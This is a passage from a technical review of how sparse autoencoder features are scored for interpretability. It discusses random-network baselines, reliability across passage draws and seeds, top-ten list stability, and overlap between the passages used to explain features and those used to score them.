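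The other half of the reply is more convincing, because some measures clearly separated the two networks. SAEs from the trained model did much better than SAEs from the random model on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. Sparse probing picks the feature that best distinguishes texts with some label, such as the writer's profession, and tests how well that feature predicts the label on new texts. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from relying on, say, gender when it should predict profession. On a related test, targeted probe perturbation, SAEs from the random model scored higher, though Karvonen and colleagues warn that scores on this test are hard to compare across networks.

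Chanin audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that nobody should use spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation at their standard settings. That leaves sparse probing as the main evidence in the reply. Even on that measure, the random network preserved a good deal of information. A classifier that read its activations directly, without an SAE, was right 84% of the time, compared with 94% for the trained network. Training adds information that SAEs can pick up, but the average interpretability score hardly reflects it.

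### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked a related question about the dictionary. They first built artificial activations, so that they knew which features an SAE ought to find. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together a few of 3,200 random directions f:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i .$$

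Here b is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, which is more guidance than is available for a real network.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs captured about two thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so it was possible to find the features, and the other three designs had achieved good reconstructions without doing so.

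In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

These percentages weight every feature equally, which makes the failure look worse than it would if features were weighted by frequency. Korznikov and colleagues drew the activation probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·². With that distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If the features each SAE found were exactly the most common ones, three designs would have covered roughly half of the features active on a typical input and TopK nearly all of them, though the rare features would still be missing.

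### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline kept the decoder fixed and another kept the encoder fixed. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction was at least 0.8.

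They chose the soft-frozen version because, after 5% of the steps in ordinary training, one SAE already captured 80% of the variation (compared with 86% at the end), and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started.

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen features per SAE, using up to 15 top passages for each, then judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the scores as 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They also report 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing tests, for example, whether changing some features can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still outputs that Parisians speak French.

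The full results vary more than this summary suggests. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2.

| Version | Variation captured | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the fixed decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Comparing a trained SAE with the best of several baselines also gives the baselines a small advantage from luck. Korznikov and colleagues tried five, counting two ways of choosing the random values for some of them. Given the variation they found between runs, picking the best of five equally good baselines would add roughly 0.01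 to the sparse probing score, about a third of the 0.03 gap.

Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across three layers and two SAE designs. With only three runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. Still, it is striking that six of the ten causal editing comparisons in which the trained SAE was not significantly better were with the soft-frozen decoder, and that these were all of the soft-frozen decoder's comparisons on that task.

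How random the soft-frozen decoder really is can be disputed. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of its 73,728 starting directions. But a direction can be useful without being an exact match. The constraint allows each decoder direction to become

$$w = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, u ,$$

where r is its random start and u is any direction at right angles to r. A decoder direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that training favours, when two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. That leaves a lot of room for learning. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 halves the learned part, to about 0.3. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, sparse probing only fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the freedom to move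 explains some of the performance but not most of it.

More importantly, the interpretability score depends on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn. Their results show that interpretable activation patterns don't require well-chosen decoder directions. The fixed-encoder baseline, which does randomise activation patterns, did much worse, with only about 30% of its BatchTopK features scoring above 0.7. The interpretability scores also come from a single training run. With 200 features per SAE and a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the trained SAEs were slightly better or no better.

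### Probes on a random BERT

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond SAEs in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Then they averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative.

Several principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences not used in its training.

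The dead salmon is a better comparison for the components than for the probe. When many unrelated components are tested, some will pass by chance, as the salmon's voxels did. Cross-validation guards against such chance results, so the probe was probably detecting real information about the review, whereas the salmon's brain had none about the photographs. Random layers pass on information about which words are present, and words like "terrible" are good evidence of a bad review. It would be a mistake to attribute this information to BERT's training.

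In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues replace the usual comparison with guessing by a comparison with random networks. They apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1} ,$$

where T is the result of interest, such as the probe's accuracy, and the count is the number of random copies that did at least as well as the trained network. They used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. At the usual 5% level, the trained network has to beat every copy.

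Using random copies instead of guessing as the baseline changed the results substantially. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a large margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effect sizes were much smaller than against guessing. In a test of whether Pythia-160M encodes the locations of places, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already held some information about location. The model's final layers still beat these copies by about 25 standard deviations, which shows that the test can also confirm a finding.

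The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its later layers beat the random copies by a wider margin, and a test that fails if one copy in 20 does as well will miss some real differences. Using more copies could give smaller p-values, but each copy requires running the analysis again. This takes little compute for a probe, but an SAE requires training another dictionary.

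Méloux and colleagues call this correction "a very low bar". In their view, the deeper problem is non-identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters θ always lead to different distributions of the data:

$$\theta \ne \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \ne P_{\theta'} .$$

If two explanations of a network predict the same observations, collecting more of those observations cannot show which is right. Suppose a feature activates on the word "trainers" in a thousand shoe adverts. The network might represent running shoes, or it might pass on the word "trainers", and both explanations fit the data perfectly. A few passages that use "trainers" to mean sports coaches would help distinguish them, because the two explanations make different predictions there. More shoe adverts or a correction for multiple tests would not.

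This diagnosis explains why a score can remain high after every statistical correction and still be weak evidence about training, but it is less well established as a general theory. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability is so far only an analogy in this field, because nobody has yet formally stated interpretability as a problem of statistical inference. The score itself is still well defined, much like accuracy on a benchmark, because it measures how well an explanation predicts activations on a stated kind of passage. The ambiguity arises when someone uses the score to conclude what the network has learned.

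### Setting a rate beside its null baseline

Suppose a team scores 200 random features from a trained network, and 140 of them (70%) pass its threshold. The team repeats every step on a network with random weights, and 110 of 200 (55%) pass. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.094 .$$

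For these two dictionaries, the trained network's rate is between 6 and 24 points higher. Supporting a claim about training in general would require several random networks and several dictionaries of each kind.

It would be wrong to conclude that 15% of the trained network's features reflect learning. Let t be the share that do, and g the share of those that pass. If the other features pass at the baseline rate b, the overall rate is

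$$r = t\,g + (1 - t)\,b , \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{r - b}{g - b} .$$

If every learned feature passes, t is 0.15/0.45, or 33%. If 80% pass, t is 60%, and if 70% pass, it is 100%. The same two rates are therefore compatible with anything from a third of the features to all of them being learned. Even if the trained and random rates were identical, every feature in the trained network could reflect learning, because learned features may be harder to explain than features that respond to one word. Heap and colleagues say their result does not imply that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks.

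Selection can also distort the comparison. If the team had trained 20 equally good dictionaries on the trained network and reported the best, about 6 points of the 70% would be due to luck. A single run on the random network would not get this boost, so the true difference would be nearer 9 points than 15. The fair baseline is the best of 20 dictionaries on the random network, because the same search would raise both rates by about the same amount. The baseline also needs the same search when the team keeps the best of several explanations or tunes a prompt.

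Some recent papers do report a count beside its baseline. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, looked for the single feature that best detected each of a set of trial attributes. It chose the feature on half the trials and computed its F1 score on the other half, then did the same with random directions and with neurons.

| | SAE features | Random directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
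| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |

Double dipping can't explain the 19 random directions, because their scores come from trials that weren't used to choose the direction. Without this baseline, a reader might have credited the SAE with all 58 features. The ratio of SAE features to random directions rises from 3 to 1 at the lower threshold to 7 to 1 at the higher one, so the stricter threshold separates the two better here. However, a team could exaggerate the ratio by picking the threshold after seeing both sets of counts.

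Baselines can also be very low. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of features, and counts a weight only if its explanation reliably scores well across ten sets of held-out text. About 15% and 10% of the weights passed in two networks trained to have few non-zero weights, compared with about 1% and almost none in two ordinary networks. The ordinary networks were trained too, so this comparison is about sparsity and doesn't show how many weights would pass in a random network.

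### Weak tests and selective reporting

A high null baseline shows that a test discriminates poorly, but it isn't evidence that anyone selected favourable results. A team that avoided every form of selection could still get 70% on a trained network where a random network gets 68%, because the test accurately measures something that has little to do with training.

A low baseline from random networks doesn't rule out selective reporting. If the random network's rate is 5%, a reported 40% is well above it, but the team may have run the experiment 20 times and left out the runs that gave 33%. Finding out how much of a feature's published score was luck requires scoring the same feature again on different text.

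## Experiments that repeat the scoring with one choice changed

Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features several times and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They worked with two dictionaries: a published one with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, and one with 65,536 features that they trained themselves for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual language model. In each experiment they aimed for about 250 active features, and they varied one of four choices:

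- the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub)
- the draw, with five random draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases).

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the experiments don't measure the effect of changing the scorer. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the researchers used a fourth metric, purity. The scorer judges how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the explanation, and purity is high if the passages that express it also have the strongest activations.

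### Reliability for each choice

The table gives each metric's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from stable differences between features. Each cell shows the value for Pythia, then the value for Apertus. The researchers consider 0.75 good and anything below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | -0.021 / -0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | -0.010 / -0.078 |
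| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording the explanation had little effect on simulation and detection scores. Drawing new passages made every metric unreliable, so a feature's score on one draw was a poor predictor of its score on the next.

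Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against using it alone. This may be due to their version of the test. Their average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing gives 0.50. If the explanations barely help the scorer, there are few stable differences between features to measure.

Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may behave differently on different text. One Pythia feature responded to bacteria and diseases in ordinary prose and to computer viruses in GitHub code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

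Detection scores on Apertus were more reliable across corpora (0.414) than across draws from the same corpus (0.071), even though a new corpus also brings new passages and so should disturb scores at least as much as a new draw. This is probably because scores varied more between features in the corpus experiment. Detection scores on the Pile had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in that experiment and 0.05 in the draw experiment, and the same amount of noise lowers reliability more when features differ less.

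### Negative reliability and shared shifts

Van der Ben and colleagues write that repeated draws gave rankings "less consistent than chance" for simulation on Pythia. The estimate of -0.021 doesn't support this, because its 95% interval includes zero, running from -0.073 to 0.036. On Apertus, however, the intervals for simulation and purity are entirely below zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain those negative estimates.

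Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, but the average simulation score varied greatly between draws, and in almost the same way for both models.

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | -0.124 | -0.128 |

The scores of two separately trained dictionaries are unlikely to rise and fall together by chance. Perhaps the software used the same random numbers for every feature, so that each draw picked passages of the same ranks in the same order, and the scorer tended to give higher scores at certain positions in the list. The averages can't confirm this, but whatever the cause, the scores of most features must have shifted together.

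The version of reliability used for draws counts a shared shift as noise. Write the score of feature i on draw k as q_i + c_k + e_ik, where c is the shift that all features have in common. With K draws, the reliability estimate comes out at roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_c^2/K}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\sigma_c^2} .$$

This is negative when the shared shifts are large enough, even if the features partly keep their order. If we solve for σ_q using the published averages and standard deviations and then leave out the shifts, the reliability is about 0.12 for simulation on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. So the shifts can explain the negative values, but the scores are very unreliable even without them.

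Feature 2208, the paper's most striking example, received nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations and variable assignments in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from -0.177 to 0.729. However, four of the five scores were within 0.09 of the average for their draw. The fifth, 0.729, was 0.456 above its draw's average.

In the draw experiment, the explainer wrote a new explanation for each draw, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the test passages. But feature 2208's score changed even though its explanation stayed almost the same. In the explainer experiment, new explanations of the same passages worsened the simulation and detection results much less than new draws did, so the passages are probably the main cause of the changes between draws.

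They matter so much partly because the tests were short. Detection used up to ten activating passages and ten others, so one more correct answer raised a score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between features within a draw.

The paper describes simulation as making a prediction for every token, but the printed prompt calls for one number per passage. If a test had ten passages, correlations between unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of 0.33. Within each draw, the standard deviation of the features' simulation scores was between 0.21 and 0.35.

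The stricter ten-passage requirement would have reduced the Apertus features from 264 to 130 and the Pythia features from 258 to 143. A larger corpus would have been a better remedy.

### Top-ten lists

Researchers often use scores to pick a few features for closer study. To see whether two runs would pick the same ones, van der Ben and colleagues compared the k highest-scoring features in each. The Jaccard index divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, and the lift divides that index by its approximate value for two random lists drawn from N features:

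$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)} .$$

A lift that sounds large can mean a small overlap. If a team scores 250 features twice and the two top tens share one feature, the lists contain 19 different features in total, and the index is 1/19, or 0.053. For random lists the index would be about 10/490, or 0.020, so the lift is 2.6. The lift would be 0 with no shared features, about 16 with five and 49 with all ten.

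With new draws on Pythia, the lift for the top-ten lists was 0.82 for simulation, 2.09 for detection, 6.19 for fuzzing and 1.68 for purity. Two simulation lists, or two detection lists, shared less than one feature on average, although the mean detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the same five draws.

The lists also changed across corpora. On Pythia, average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 on code to 0.705 on the Pile, and the lift was 0.68. But after rewording, the lift for detection was about 43, so about nine of the ten features stayed on the list.

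Ties may distort some of these comparisons. Detection scores on Pythia had a reliability of 0.747 across two explainers, but the two top-ten lists shared only about one feature. Because the scores come in steps of 0.05, many features can tie for the last places in a top ten, and which of them make the list then depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Pipeline choices against architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices account for more variance in scores than SAE architecture does. In their detailed results, architecture's share is 15% for detection on Apertus and at most 3% everywhere else. Their main text gives somewhat different figures, including 11% instead of 15%. The shares of the five sources add up to about 100% for each metric, so the total can't include differences between features. A draw share of 50% therefore can't be half of all the variation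 in scores.

The comparison also seems to measure architecture differently from the rest. The table lists the reported shares for simulation on Pythia next to the range of the average scores.

| What changed | Lowest and highest average | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | -0.124 to 0.522 | 50% |
| Corpus | 0.567 to 0.705 | 38% |
| Explainer | 0.740 to 0.753 | 5% |
| Wording | 0.634 to 0.670 | 4% |
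| Architecture | 0.602 to 0.756 | 2% |

Changing the architecture moved the average score slightly more than changing the corpus did, yet the architecture share is about a twentieth as large. This is probably because nobody can match features across architectures, so the architecture share can reflect only differences between averages. The corpus share also includes changes in individual features' scores, which largely cancel out in an average over 250 features.

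The average simulation score varied about four times as much between draws as between architectures, which supports a warning about draws. The finding does not show that architecture matters less than corpus when teams compare average scores.

### A test with much higher reliability

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reports far more stable scores. The study is mainly about flaws in scoring data, but it includes a split-half test, which compares features' scores on two halves of the available passages. The test used 49 GPT-2 features with fixed explanations and one scorer, a commercial model called Jev that chooses among set answers. Chen used the agreement between halves to estimate the highest correlation the scores could have with another measure. This ceiling was 0.925 for scores on passages stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, and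 0.888 for scores on newly collected passages.

Differences between the tests could account for most of the gap. Chen kept each explanation fixed and had the scorer predict an activation for every token, so a feature's score was based on several hundred predictions. The passages also mixed activating and non-activating text. An explanation could score higher by helping the scorer tell the two apart, which is easier than ranking ten passages that all activate the feature strongly. Randomness in the scorer had almost no effect, since repeated predictions for the same tokens correlated at 0.995 or more.

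So the two results are compatible, and 49 features with one scorer can't show that simulation is reliable in general. The features' scores also agreed less closely (rank correlation 0.732) between Chen's two sets of passages, which differed in length and composition.

Even with a reliability of 0.9, luck partly determines which features make a top-ten list. If scores are normally distributed, about six of the top ten among 250 features would make the list again on a second draw.

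Choosing between explanations of one feature is even harder, so a test that separates features well can still be poor at separating two similar explanations. Chen scored 105 explanations for the 49 features, with two for most features. Two halves of the same set of passages gave different best explanations for 25% of features with the stored passages and 31% with the new ones.

### Training the dictionary again

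These experiments all changed the scoring and kept the dictionary fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, instead changed only the seed that sets an SAE's starting values. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They called a feature shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

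Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a dictionary with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features that recurred in more dictionaries had higher detection scores on average, but some that didn't recur also scored well. One, described as responding to definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and scored 0.46. A feature that scores well on fresh passages may therefore not recur in another training run.

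Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated that features recurred about 75% of the time on average. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% appeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than those for Pythia, but the dictionaries were half the size and the matching rule, which compared only decoder directions, was looser.

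The share of features that almost never recurred also depended on the type of SAE. It was only 0.3% for a standard ReLU SAE of similar sparsity, though that SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. For the main type, more training lowered the share until it levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs tend to lie in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Two runs can cover the same plane with different axes, and neither set is the true one. In a synthetic test, they put 20 of 100 known features in a shared plane. Features learned for that plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, while the others recurred in almost every run. An unstable feature may therefore describe something real in the network without being the only way to describe it.

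Recurrence separated trained from random networks, but detection scores did not. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds, yet detection scores could still be high. Recurrence is therefore a useful second measurement, though it requires training more dictionaries.

Changing the amount of training data can also change which features a dictionary contains while having little effect on its average interpretability score. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Average interpretability scores changed much less. In one configuration of a different design, they were 0.703 at 5 million tokens,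 0.715 at 50 million and 0.712 for the reference.

If a team trains several equally good seeds and reports the highest interpretability rate, the selection raises that rate by only a few percentage points, as calculated earlier. Searching all the seeds for striking features is a bigger concern. If 35% of the features in each of nine dictionaries appear in none of the others, that adds up to about 103,000 different features, more than three full dictionaries. The team has many more chances to find an impressive one, and a reader who trains a tenth dictionary may not find it at all.

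The team should report the rates for all its seeds and the number of seeds in which each displayed feature recurs. If it needs a single dictionary, it can choose the seed before scoring. It could also follow Gerasimov and colleagues, who pool features from several runs and build a new dictionary from those that recur most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Its interpretability rate would describe only the pooled dictionary, though, and might be higher than a typical run's.

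### The stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own scores before comparing SAEs. A team picks one factor to vary, by default the draw, and repeats the whole evaluation several times. A metric passes if its reliability is at least 0.5 and the lift of its top-k lists is at least 2. On Pythia, the five-draw experiment took 5,970 calls to a language model and about six hours, so most teams could run the check. Comparing the explanations with each other takes fewer resources but doesn't work, as feature 2208 shows.

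The lift threshold is too low to protect anyone who selects features. With 250 features and lists of ten, a lift of 2 means that two lists share fewer than one feature on average. It also doesn't match the reliability threshold of 0.5, which would give a lift of about 6 if scores were normally distributed. A team that wants half of its top ten to reappear in the second list should require a lift of about 16.

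A team that fails the check can average each feature's score over several draws. If the noise is independent between draws, the average of K draws has a reliability of

$$R_K = \frac{K R}{1 + (K-1) R} .$$

For detection on Pythia, where R was 0.178, five draws would raise R to 0.52 and fourteen would raise it to 0.75. Longer tests should have a similar effect.

Passing the check is a minimum condition, as van der Ben and colleagues say. The check can't detect a misleading metric or a search through many dictionaries.

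Under their reporting checklist, teams should report at least one stability measure, and a team that used a single draw should state this as a limitation. Besides the omissions already noted, the checklist has no entry for the scorer, although the choice of scorer made a large difference in Choi and colleagues' tests.

### Features, rates and comparisons

This evidence weakens claims about individual features the most. In the draw experiment, no metric had a reliability above 0.35 on either model, and most top-ten lists barely overlapped. Chen's results suggest that a longer test on mixed passages can fix much of this, but a published score from a short test deserves little trust until someone repeats the test. If the claim is about the network and not just one dictionary, the feature should also recur under other seeds.

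Interpretability rates vary less between draws when the average score is stable, as it was for detection, but they can still change greatly. If simulation scores on Pythia were normally distributed within each draw, about 54% of features would pass a threshold of 0.5 on draw 2 and fewer than 1% on draw 4.

When two dictionaries are compared on the same kind of sample, a shift that affects both scores largely cancels, but other differences in procedure can still determine which dictionary scores higher. In the architecture experiment on Apertus, the BatchTopK dictionary had an average detection score of 0.700, against 0.619 and 0.618 for the other two designs. The same dictionary averaged 0.617 in the explainer experiment, also on the Pile and with Gemini Flash as the explainer. Its whole lead could therefore come from the features and passages each experiment happened to use.

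## Audits of the text examples used for scoring

Scoring a feature again on new passages shows how much of its score was luck, but it can't expose a fault in how researchers choose passages, because every new draw will have the same fault. For example, van der Ben and colleagues always redrew from the 100 passages that activated each feature most strongly, so none of their draws tested weaker activations. Finding such faults requires an audit of the test items.

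### Why the strongest examples suggest a cleaner concept

Feature 812, the hypothetical feature from the first section, activates strongly on delayed trains and flights and weakly on postponed meetings and hearings. The explanation "Delays to trains and flights" scored 0.69 on ten passages that included both kinds. The same explanation of the same feature would have scored 0.83 if the researcher had left out the weakly activating passages about the meeting and the hearing. Also replacing the sentence about the punctual express with a random one, which would rarely mention trains, would have raised the score to 1.00.

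*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the strongest examples can be misleading. BERT represents a sentence as a list of numbers. For a given position in the list, the researchers ranked the sentences of a corpus by the number there and had annotators look for a pattern in the top sentences. One position seemed to stand for a different, incompatible thing in each of three corpora. Across four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per position.

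They found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for 25 positions, 82% of those for 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the positions), and 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. If each position and direction counts as one observation, the difference between 80% and 82% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The experiment therefore shows that ranking sentences along an arbitrary direction usually produces an apparent pattern, but it can't show that BERT's own positions are no better than random directions.

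This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from one region of the vector space, so they resemble each other. A corpus covers only a small part of English, and a different corpus can put a different kind of sentence at the far end. This may not apply equally to SAE features, which are zero on most text, so later tests on neurons and features matter more here.

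In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested a sample of 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 by OpenAI's method. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each explanation, and the researchers put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the explanation.

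One would expect the 50% result from explanations that describe only the strongest activations. However, the test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. With a higher cutoff, more of the activating text would probably have fitted the explanations.

The 64% reflects explanations that are too broad, which OpenAI's mixture of five top passages and five random ones rarely detects. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is wrong, but the test can expose the error only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus does, the chance of at least one such passage among five is

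$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p .$$

When one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a real unit that activates on "stop" only after words like "don't" and "can't". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. They warn that this failure gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

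Scoring explanations on activating passages from the whole range of activations would catch those that are too narrow. Explanations written from the whole range tend to do better on such tests, which EleutherAI attributed to the match between the passages used for explaining and scoring. A team that takes both sets from the top activations also matches them, but may never learn how well the explanation works on passages with weaker activations.

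An evaluation can catch explanations that are too broad only if its non-activating passages include near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 passages per feature in which the tested feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. These passages make the test harder, so scores on them aren't comparable with scores on random passages.

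In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using explanations. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and had the model write ten similar texts. They measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

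Each feature was tested on only ten new texts, so chance could explain many of the 82. If all 1,347 features activated on 80% of similar texts, and the texts were independent, about 44 features would still activate on five or fewer of their ten. Almost none would activate on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23. The new texts were not obviously poor matches either. Annotators who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Low sensitivity was uncommon among these features, but their high interpretability scores did not rule it out.

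### Passages shared by the explainer and the scorer

An explanation can fit accidental details of the passages used to write it. If most of the explainer's passages for feature 812 happen to mention Leeds, it might write "Delays to trains in northern England". That explanation would do better on those passages than on others, so reusing them for scoring would raise its score.

The increase depends on how many passages the two sets share. Suppose the scorer recognises 90% of activating passages that the explainer saw and 80% of new ones. If the explainer saw all the activating passages used for scoring, balanced accuracy would be 0.05 higher than if it saw none, because activating passages determine half of that score. If it saw a quarter of them, balanced accuracy would be about 0.01 higher.

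Delphi is EleutherAI's software library for explaining and scoring features. According to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, the sampler divides passages into a training set for the explainer and a testing set for evaluation. While rebuilding the sampler, Chen found that the two sets overlap. Chen lists this as a finding that was not preregistered and does not report the size of the overlap. There appears to be no published estimate elsewhere.

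It is also unclear which published scores the overlap affected. Chen examined a recent version of delphi, while Paulo and colleagues used an older one that EleutherAI keeps on a separate branch. Until someone measures the overlap in both versions, it justifies checking the code behind a score but not lowering the score.

Overlap could affect some features much more than others. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes a typical design, with 40 activating passages for the explainer and 50 for the scorer, both spread over ten levels of activation. If software drew these two sets independently from N available passages, they would share 2,000/N passages on average. A feature with 10,000 passages would usually have none in common, but one with 200 would have about ten, a fifth of its activating test items. Large dictionaries tend to have more rare features,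 so independent draws could favour them in a comparison. (Chen doesn't describe the cause of the overlap in delphi, so this calculation isn't an estimate of it.)

Strict separation can exclude features that don't have enough passages for both sets. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discarded any feature that had no activations left after its strongest ones were masked. Tian and colleagues required 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and required at least 90% of a feature's shortened passages to still activate it. These filters removed 51% of features from dictionaries with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. Removing double dipping this way can therefore change which features a team's rate describes.

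Separate passages from the same article may still be near-duplicates. Two sentences about one rail strike, for example, will probably share names and places. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by using different articles for explanation and evaluation, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.

### Scoring the items without the explanation

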